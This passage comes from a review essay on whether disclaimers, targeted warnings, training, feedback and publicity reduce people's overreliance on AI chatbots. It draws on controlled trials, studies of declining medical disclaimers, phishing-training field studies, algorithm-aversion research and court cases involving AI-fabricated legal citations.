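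The benefit depended on how obvious the AI's failures already were, and on whether participants could find the right answer once they knew that the AI was probably wrong. For example, someone who can't tell two kinds of gull apart gains little from learning that the AI can't either. Although the notes changed people's decisions, they had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. In the experiments by Spearing and colleagues, a warning changed trust without clearly changing how much the AI influenced people, so in both cases trust ratings would have given the wrong impression of the effect on behaviour.

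The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from naming the weakness and how much came from placing the notes beside the items they described, like the warning strip on the top drawer of the filing cabinet. No group saw a general warning in the same place. Only 25 people did each task under each condition. The AI's weak spots were also easy to define because it sorted items into categories. To write similar notes for a chatbot, its maker would have to measure error rates for many kinds of question and recognize which kind a user was asking.

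### Can a disclaimer make people trust AI more?

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that disclaimers can increase trust, because some people take an admission of fallibility as a sign of honesty or self-awareness. This is plausible, since a salesman who mentions a small defect in a car may seem more believable about the rest of it.

Todkar's study gives the idea little support. It asked 52 people, mostly young and highly educated, to rate short paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI. The paragraphs had no disclaimer, a small or bold disclaimer at the end, or a banner at the top. Respondents rated how much they trusted each paragraph, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, but they did not make any decisions or check anything.

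The claim that disclaimers raise trust rests on some of the respondents' written comments, including one from a person who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. The trust ratings show only that trust stayed fairly high when there were disclaimers. The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people felt it had influenced them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its influence at an average of 3.12 when there was no disclaimer and 3.40 when it was in bold type. The influence ratings can't be very accurate, since people reported moderate influence from a disclaimer that wasn't there.

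The larger randomised trials don't support the claim either. In the first experiment by Spearing and colleagues, ChatGPT's disclaimer had no significant effect on trust. Bo and colleagues found that people rated the AI's advice as less helpful when it came with a reminder to verify it. In the trial by Nahar and colleagues, the warning led people to rate false answers as less accurate but didn't change their ratings of true ones. Some people may well react as Todkar describes, but there is no sign that they outnumber those who become more careful.

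A survey of real use suggests the opposite of Todkar's claim. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) studied a German university whose own chatbot showed a warning about false information only on its login page, while ChatGPT displayed its notice permanently. The 116 respondents who regularly used both said they trusted the university's chatbot more and noticed fewer hallucinations in it. If a permanent notice increased trust, ChatGPT should have had an advantage. But the university's chatbot also carried the university's logo and offered better privacy, either of which could explain the result. Respondents might have noticed fewer errors in it because it made fewer, or because nothing on the screen reminded them to look.

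### The decline of medical disclaimers

While researchers were testing whether disclaimers work, chatbots largely stopped including them in answers to medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 questions, based on what patients search for online, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if the model wrote that it was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

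The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the decline is large even without it. Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their results for the four 2025 models, which average about 10% because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added many disclaimers. The figures for text questions are more consistent.

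Even when disclaimers were common, their frequency only loosely matched the danger of a mistake. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can also be fatal. With images, models added disclaimers more often to high-risk cases, such as mammograms that suggested cancer. Models that interpreted images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues consider this a safety concern because even accurate models make errors, and users may mistake a confident answer for a doctor's opinion.

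For mental health, the more recent *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. The questions covered 19 cases and were written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person affected. About 11% of the answers contained a disclaimer. More than half of the models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. A user's chance of seeing a disclaimer therefore depends mostly on which model she uses.

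The 11% is not evidence that disclaimers have returned since 2025, because mental health was among the subjects where they had always been most common, and the two studies used different questions and models. Both studies sent their questions through the interface that software developers use, so the change they document is in the chatbots' answers, and they would have missed any permanent notice in a chatbot's app.

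Flathers and colleagues also found that 85% of the answers recommended seeing a professional. Sharma and colleagues deliberately left such advice out of their count, because it doesn't tell users what the model can't do. But it may be a more useful warning than "I am not a doctor", because users don't have to work out what to do next. Most people know how to check an answer with their doctor, even if getting an appointment is slow or expensive.

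Neither study shows whether patients are worse off without the disclaimers, because both recorded what models wrote and not what people did with it. The trials of general warnings suggest that a standard sentence in every medical answer would prevent few mistakes. A warning that appeared only when an answer about drug interactions was doubtful might prevent more, but the old disclaimers were not targeted in this way.

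### Short trials and months of use

In their June 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to introduce but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They found information about where an AI tends to fail more promising, though the evidence is limited. They also point out that organisations that post disclaimers usually advertise their chatbots too, and the advertising can undo any scepticism the disclaimers create.

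Only three of the 18 studies in the review's table, the trials by Kıyak, Bo, Spearing and their colleagues, tested a general warning. The table leaves out the trial by Nahar and colleagues, in which a general warning did help people recognize false answers. The four trials fit the conclusion that general warnings have mixed effects better than the conclusion that they are useless. There is no more evidence for specific warnings, which comes mainly from Cabrera and colleagues' experiment and the Boston University study. None of the studies in the review compared answers on a risky subject with answers on a safer one, though the Boston University study, which is also missing from the table, did compare two tasks.

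Errors were probably easier to notice in all these trials than they are in everyday use. Two-thirds of the answers that Nahar and colleagues showed were false, and about half of the LSAT advice was wrong, so participants soon had good reason to be suspicious. In everyday use, a warning can weaken over time as users see long runs of good answers and get used to the warning itself. Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best for new users and in short interactions.

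Short trials can also miss gradual changes in users. MIT News describes a study from the MIT Media Lab in which people relied on AI to verify facts for a month and became worse at detecting misinformation without it. The study did not test a warning, but it suggests that warnings may depend on a skill that users are gradually losing.

The trials could also underestimate the effect of warnings. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment could earn a bonus of at most 26 cents, and nobody would lose a job or a court case by following bad advice. As in the early studies of browser warnings, participants may therefore have been less careful than they are in real life. Most of the trials recorded only judgements or final answers, so they would not have shown whether a warning led people to look something up.

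A chatbot company could run a better trial, much as Google did with browser warnings. It could show a notice to a random half of its users for several months and record how often users in both groups opened a source or corrected an answer. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, and the notice raises the share of errors that users catch from 25.3% to 31.8%, as one did for subtle falsehoods in the trial by Nahar and colleagues. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need roughly 750 errors, or about 38,000 answers, for each group, and somewhat more if many answers came from the same users. A popular chatbot produces that many answers very quickly, but having experts identify the wrong ones would be expensive.

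## Trials of training, feedback, payment and first-hand experience of errors

Most of the warnings in these trials took a few seconds to read. Users might learn more from a course, from feedback that shows which of their answers were wrong, or from catching a tool in a mistake themselves. Researchers have tested all three, and feedback has most clearly changed how people use AI advice. People who have been trained still follow a lot of bad advice.

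### Trained doctors and bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that 44 doctors in Pakistan joined in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside ordinary reference material. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

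Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three must have been about 28 points.

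So the course did not make these doctors safe from bad advice. It is unclear whether it helped at all, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may have arisen because sound recommendations helped the first group, not because flawed ones harmed the second.

Long professional experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion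 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

A second trial tested a way to help doctors trained to use AI at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were flawed. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Three other language models supplied the ratings. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the individual ratings, but the result shows that trained doctors could still benefit from a specific warning beside the answer.

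### Short lessons for the public

Few members of the public will take a 20-hour course. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested something much shorter on Australians who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Participants saw an animation or a set of images about the risks of asking ChatGPT health questions, or they saw neither. The researchers analysed answers from 592 people, who rated on a scale from 1 to 5 how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions:

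| | Animation | Images | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |

The lessons made people less interested in asking the tool higher-risk questions, such as whether to see a doctor about certain symptoms or what a blood test result meant. They did not change people's interest in using it to learn about a health condition, which counted as lower risk. A general warning can't be expected to have such a selective effect. Trust in the tool also fell, but people did not reject it altogether.

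The trial measured what people said they would do. Ayre and colleagues warn that people may not act on their intentions, and that outside a study they might not finish the animation. The animation lowered the intention to ask risky questions by about 0.7 standard deviations. If the ratio in Webb and Sheeran's analysis holds here, behaviour would change by about 0.4 standard deviations, which would still be useful. But participants had just learned which questions the researchers considered risky, so some may have given the answers they thought were expected.

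These lessons can go out of date, as can warnings that name a task. Ayre and colleagues based the key messages on what ChatGPT could do between November 2023 and May 2024. They note that it has since become able to draw on real sources.

Some evidence suggests that a short course can change what people do, at least for a while. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a two-hour workshop improved how middle-school students used a language model in a science task. The study presents this as the start of a habit, not lasting expertise. It also recommends judging AI literacy courses by behaviour as well as self-reports, because students may know how to question an explanation but still not do so when they see a fluent answer.

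### Eight months of phishing training

Companies have tested anti-phishing training in larger and longer field trials than any AI course has had. Spotting phishing is much like spotting AI errors, since people have to notice that plausible text is false while they are trying to get something else done.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre. The centre randomly assigned the employees to five groups and sent every employee a fake phishing email each month for eight months. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link landed on a training page with either written advice or an interactive exercise. In the control group, the link led to an error message.

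Employees in the training groups clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer of the emails than the control group did. The content of the email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about holiday policy fooled 30.8%. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

The 1.7-point difference probably understates the effect of training on people who receive it. Only people who clicked saw a training page, and about a tenth of recipients clicked on a typical email, so many people in the training groups went untrained for much of the study. This is also a weakness of the method, because people who don't click this month get no training before next month's email, which may fool them.

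More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking on a phishing link than those who started one but didn't finish. Ho and colleagues found no such benefit among people who finished the written version, which suggests that the exercise itself taught people something and that more conscientious people being more likely to finish may not be the whole explanation. Laboratory studies of phishing training have reported better results, perhaps because volunteers spend several minutes on material that employees close at once.

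The centre also required employees to take a longer cybersecurity course every year. Those who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier. This comparison would miss a permanent benefit, but any benefit probably fades quickly, since earlier studies found that people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within about five months.

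Results from other companies are no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees, half of the participants could see a training page after a dangerous click. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 in the other. A later study by the same team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that rewards brought no benefit and that training could make employees overconfident. According to Ho and colleagues, training in the later study reduced clicks slightly, but an email that only threatened consequences for the next failure worked just as well. The training may therefore have helped more by reminding employees of the risk than by teaching them anything new.

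A course on AI could work better than a page that appears after a mistake, because people who sign up for it have set the time aside. But it could also work less well, because a chatbot's false statement may contain no visible clue, whereas employees can often spot a phishing email by checking the sender and the link. An employer with a legal duty to promote AI literacy would learn little about whether the course worked by counting how many people completed it.

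### Payment and feedback

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles of this type to test how readily people adopt an AI's answer without thinking it through. They call this "cognitive surrender". Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o on the same page or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

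In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to a chatbot. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same tempting answer without help. A better measure is the share of puzzles people solved. Participants with no chatbot solved 45.8%. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, so wrong advice lowered their score by about 14 points. People with the chatbot were also more confident than people working alone, although about half of its answers were wrong.

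Shaw and Nave then tried to make people more careful. In an experiment with 450 people online, some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The others got neither money nor feedback. The figures are percentages:

| | Neither | Payment and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answers after consulting it | 20.0 | 42.3 |
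| Followed its right answers after consulting it | 87.6 | 92.2 |
| Solved the puzzle with no chatbot available | 42.4 | 64.2 |
| Solved it when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Solved it when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7 | 45.5 |

Payment and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, and people followed slightly more of the right ones. They became better at telling good advice from bad, which most warnings in earlier trials did not achieve. But when they asked for an answer and it was wrong, they still followed it 58% of the time.

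The table also shows that payment and feedback helped people most when they had no chatbot. Compared with working alone, using a chatbot that was wrong lowered the unpaid group's score by about 12 points and the paid group's by about 19, because the paid group solved more puzzles correctly on their own. With a chatbot that was wrong half the time, the paid group solved 63.3% of the puzzles, about as many as without it. If the chatbot had been wrong one time in ten and they had behaved the same way, they would have solved about 77%, so its lack of overall benefit depends on the error rate the researchers chose.

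Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered. Money alone may not be enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice had this effect even when it was wrong and people had a financial incentive to be accurate.

In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, time pressure made little difference to how often people followed a chatbot's wrong answers. Some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but after consulting the chatbot they followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6% among people with unlimited time. Students at Boston University had blamed a deadline for not checking ChatGPT's mathematics. Time pressure may matter more in such cases because a long calculation leaves no time for a second attempt, while 30 seconds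 may be enough for a short puzzle.

The evidence that feedback works by itself is stronger. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with a language model that argued for an answer chosen by the researchers. Some participants had a helpful model, which argued for the right answer on the early questions, and others had an unhelpful one, which always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they had not learned which model to believe.

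Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard. In a preliminary test, students got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. The researchers also forbade participants to look anything up, so the feedback was almost their only way to discover the model's errors. An accountant who asks about her own field will notice more errors, but people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

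News coverage resembles the experimental condition without feedback. A reader learns that chatbots make mistakes, but not which of the answers she used last month were wrong. A firm could tell her, for example by checking a sample of her AI-assisted work and showing her the errors. These experiments suggest this would change her habits more than another article would.

### People who abandon an algorithm

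Ten years ago, psychologists worried more about people trusting algorithms too little than too much. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five experiments in which people gave up a good statistical model after watching it make errors. In the first, 361 people predicted how well business school applicants would do as students and in their early careers. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each followed by the true result. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten applicants would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

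In this task, the model's forecasts had a correlation of .53 with the real results, compared with .16 for people's own. Yet those who had seen the model's forecasts and results were much less likely to choose it than those who had not. The same happened when people predicted how many airline passengers left each US state, where their error was nearly twice the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and even they tended to avoid it. Seeing a human forecaster make larger mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

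Other experiments soon limited this conclusion. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, another paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust in an accurate system grew as people saw its results, but fell for a time whenever following it had made their own answer worse. People also made larger errors after such a fall in trust.

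In all of this work, people saw the errors themselves or had no information about errors. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied reported failures instead. People who learned that one government AI system had failed expected other government AI systems to fail too. They generalized less from one human official to another, because they saw AI systems as more alike than people are. A story about ChatGPT could therefore damage the reputation of every chatbot. That would be partly fair, since all chatbots sometimes invent things, but unfair to the more accurate ones. But people who expect a chatbot to fail may still use its answers.

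People have reacted more mildly to language models' errors than the 2015 experiments would suggest. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

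If the tool kept succeeding at the rate they had seen, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. From the best version to the worst, bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. People undervalued the best version by far the most, perhaps because they had to write the prompts themselves and doubted that they could. Since everyone saw at least one error, the experiment can't measure the effect of the first one, but it does show that four more errors in ten attempts didn't make people give up the tool.

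Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference. This matters for publicity because some of the best-known stories about AI concern mistakes a child would not make, such as miscounting the letters in a word. These stories may be easier to remember without making readers more careful.

Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that people are not averse to AI advice. When participants received feedback, a language model persuaded them 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. A good record also increased the model's influence more than it increased a human's. Outside the laboratory, 49% of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said that experiencing hallucinations had not changed their trust, while 31% described a significant loss.

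### Why aversion and overreliance coexist

People in the 2015 experiments saw every error because the true result appeared beside each forecast. Chatbot users often have to find errors themselves, and they can't react to the ones they miss. This would explain why Jones and colleagues found that people learned only when they got feedback. It also means that a user can react quickly to errors she notices but still accept most of a chatbot's errors because she misses them.

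The people who rejected the statistical model could also use their own judgement instead, though they may have overrated it. A person who asks a chatbot to explain a letter in a language she can't read has no comparable alternative, and neither did many of the people who kept their recalled percolators.

The statistical model also saved participants no work. They had to make their own ten forecasts whichever method they chose, and the choice affected only their pay. A chatbot can write in a minute a memo that would take an afternoon, so a user who abandons it loses that time saving, and one who checks everything loses part of it. Chatbot answers are also easy to edit, which may make people more comfortable with an imperfect tool, as it did with forecasts. A lawyer who rewrites two paragraphs of a draft may feel in charge of it without having looked up any cases.

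Finally, the two lines of research concern different decisions. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to accept or reject a forecaster once, for all ten rounds, but people over-rely on a tool one answer at a time, after they have decided to use it. In medicine, too, publicity led people to drop a treatment more easily than it led doctors to monitor one. Some readers of a story about hallucination may therefore stop using chatbots, while those who keep using them check answers no more than before. Studying both groups would require counting the people who quit as well as surveying current users.

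No experiment has yet varied the visibility of errors, the alternatives available and the effort saved together, so nobody can say how much each contributes. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that visibility is not the whole explanation. Their paid participants learned after every puzzle whether they had got it wrong, could reason through it themselves instead, and lost money by accepting a bad answer. When they asked for an answer and got a bad one, they still accepted it more than half the time, on puzzles that take a minute or two of thought.

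## Fabricated citations in court filings and other public records

Participants in these trials had little to lose by accepting a bad answer, but a lawyer can lose money, clients or a licence. When a court filing cites a case that a chatbot invented, the judge often writes about it in a public decision, and there are now more than 2,000 such decisions.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for helpful past decisions, and it invented several, complete with quotations. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the response on 1 March 2023. According to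 Midpage's case summary, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, LoDuca did not meaningfully check the citations.

Avianca's lawyers were the first to notice, writing in their reply of 15 March that they could not find several of the cases. In April the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the missing decisions, and on 25 April LoDuca filed excerpts from the invented opinions as if they were real. Mata's lawyers began to admit the truth only on 25 May, after Castel had ordered one of them to explain why he should not face a penalty.

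On 22 June Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to write to each judge ChatGPT named as an author of the six nonexistent opinions, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Castel dismissed Mata's claim but did not refer the lawyers for professional discipline.

In the *Mata v. Avianca* order, Castel accepted that lawyers may use reliable AI for help, as long as they make sure that what they file is accurate. Ambrogi (2023), in *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases*, reports that the lawyers might have avoided a penalty if they had confessed soon after Avianca questioned the citations. The $5,000 penalty was therefore for the cover-up at least as much as for the failure to check.

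The case reached the front page of the New York Times, according to the legal news site Above the Law. Judges quoted Castel's opinion in later rulings, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) mentions two of these, from 2024 and 2025. Probably few AI failures have become better known among the people most likely to repeat them. The story also concerned a single task, and lawyers already knew how to look up a case. If publicity can change practice anywhere, it should have done so here, and Willison predicted at the time that it would.

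### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025 after finding little data on hallucinations in law. He includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Most entries concern invented cases, but others involve false quotations from real cases, misdescribed rules and, in a suit against United Airlines, an apparently AI-generated medical report.

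An entry doesn't mean that the court punished anyone. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction, and many of the rest recorded a warning or an order to explain.

The database grew quickly at first, from the 116 cases Willison reported in late May 2025 to 149 on 8 June, according to the trade site eDiscovery Today. A copy from 18 May 2026 lists 1,455 cases. ComplexDiscovery, another trade site, reported 2,022 on 7 September, and Vaquill reported 2,184 for 10 October. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave the latest figure, 2,334, on 23 November.

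Charlotin's view of the trend changed during 2026. In early April he thought the rate was still rising and mentioned a recent day with ten cases from ten courts (Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026)). By May he was telling Scientific American that the flow of cases had seemed to grow exponentially but had reached "a plateau of around 350, 400 decisions a quarter".

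The later counts mostly support Charlotin. Growth had stopped, though at a somewhat higher level than he thought. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The running total shows a similar rate, rising by 879 between 18 May and 23 November, or about 420 a quarter.

It is less clear that the number is now falling. Subtracting Robert's 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 decisions from earlier years, so courts must have made about 1,406 by the end of March. But Charlotin's total in early April was only a little above 1,200, so he had yet to find roughly 200 of them. If he is missing as many today, and half of them date from the third quarter, the drop from 462 to 376 disappears.

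Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. He also told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

### Who files them

People who represented themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted, or 59%. The share is similar in Britain. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) attributes 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to this group and 18% to lawyers and law firms. Lee warns that these figures don't show which group makes more errors, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI.

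Many people who represent themselves may never have seen news about lawyers being disciplined, or may not have thought it was relevant to them. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson cite courts which observed that such litigants often don't know AI can invent cases. These litigants also lack access to the paid databases that lawyers use to look cases up. Courts could tell them about the problem directly, but Liu and colleagues found that the instructions courts give to people without lawyers don't mention it. The theory of checking suggests that this group faces two obstacles, because they underestimate how often AI makes errors and find its citations hard to check.

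Lawyers should be a fairer test of whether publicity changes behaviour. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, analysed 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 in which lawyers had filed material with known or suspected AI errors. The cases involved 129 law firms and public bodies. Half were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The AI tool is known from the record in 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

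A solo lawyer has no junior colleague to check her citations and may not pay for a good legal database. Pfefferkorn suggests that these gaps make AI especially attractive to overworked lawyers in small offices. The figures fit this explanation, but they don't prove that small firms are more careless. Proving it would require knowing how many court documents small firms file and how many of those they draft with AI. Large firms might also catch more of their errors before filing, or settle them quietly with the other side.

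Pfefferkorn notes that dozens of cases were added to the database after July 2024, when the American Bar Association issued a formal opinion warning about these tools. She thinks some lawyers never read the news stories and later appear in one themselves.

### What lawyers say when courts catch them

Lawyers' explanations offer some evidence about why publicity failed to change their behaviour. In many of the cases Pfefferkorn read, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can give inaccurate results. If that is true, publicity did not even make these lawyers aware of the risk, and more of it might help.

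Other lawyers blame lack of time. Liu and colleagues cite three such American cases from 2025 and 2026. Charlotin's list also includes an Israeli lawyer who sued the airline Ryanair on his own behalf, cited judgments that did not exist and said he had filed in haste. He partly won his claim, but the judge refused to award him costs. Someone who skips a check for lack of time may already know that chatbots invent cases.

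An Oregon lawyer told a court that he had used Microsoft's Copilot only to correct grammar and improve awkward sentences. The court closed the matter without formal sanctions. A lawyer who thought he was only editing could have read about the Avianca case and still missed the danger, because that case involved legal research.

Some explanations are false. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who discovered the invented cases before a hearing, did not alert the court and blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day but had to serve only 90 days.

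Explanations given to a judge are poor evidence of motive, since a lawyer facing a fine will choose the one that sounds most forgivable. Honesty may work better than an excuse. Belanger (2025), in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, looked at 23 cases that ended in sanctions and found that judges in many of them described admitting the use of AI as the simplest way to avoid or reduce a penalty.

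### Lawyers who do it again

Lawyers who file fabricated citations more than once can't claim they didn't know about the problem. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who, after learning that one of his filings cited a made-up case, promised that it would not happen again. One of the justices noted that the lawyer cited more nonexistent cases at the end of his next sentence.

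The same thing happened in two other cases. In a New York foreclosure appeal, the opening brief cited six nonexistent cases. After the other side pointed this out, the lawyer acknowledged "a serious error" in a reply brief that contained more fabrications. The filings contained 23 fake citations in all, according to the New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage*. In June 2026, lawyers from an American anti-pornography campaign group filed a corrected brief that also contained fake cases (Masnick 2026, *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*).

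These lawyers would have learned nothing new from more publicity, because they already knew that the tool had failed on their own work and embarrassed them. They may have used the same tool to make the correction, or had a deadline for it that was as tight as the first one.

Only five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared more than once, and together they account for 12 of the 114 cases. One of them had four of those cases within 30 days, so he may have filed some of the documents before any judge had rebuked him. Most of the other lawyers had not reappeared by October 2025. Being caught may have taught them to check, but many had been caught only a few months earlier, and others may have offended again unnoticed.

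### Heavier penalties and the chance of getting one

Judges have responded with harsher penalties. A federal judge in Indiana wrote in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". In March 2026 an order in Oregon brought one lawyer's sanctions and costs to about $110,000, some 22 times the penalty in the Avianca case. In June a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

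The typical penalty is much smaller. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median of those was $3,000, less than the Avianca lawyers paid in 2023. Courts also disagree about whether to punish at all. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases.

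The severity of a deterrent is the size of the penalty, and its certainty is the chance that a lawyer who files an invented case will be penalized. Suppose courts want each invented case to cost lawyers $100 on average. They could impose a $100,000 fine for one offence in 1,000, or a $1,000 fine for one offence in ten. The checking formula gives the same result for both policies because the average loss is the same.

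A lawyer who files 20 invented cases during her career has about a 2% chance of ever paying the large fine, but an 88% chance of paying the small one at least once. If lawyers give rare events too little weight, as people who learned from experience did in Hertwig and colleagues' gambles, the small, frequent fine should change more habits. A record fine does have one advantage with no equivalent in the laboratory gambles, because newspapers describe it to thousands of lawyers who have never been caught.

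The chance that a fake citation will be caught may be increasing. Judges have started to admonish lawyers for failing to notice fake citations in their opponents' filings, according to an ABA Journal report that the blogger Currier reposted in June 2026. This gives lawyers a reason to look up every case their opponents cite, and citation-checking software makes that easier.

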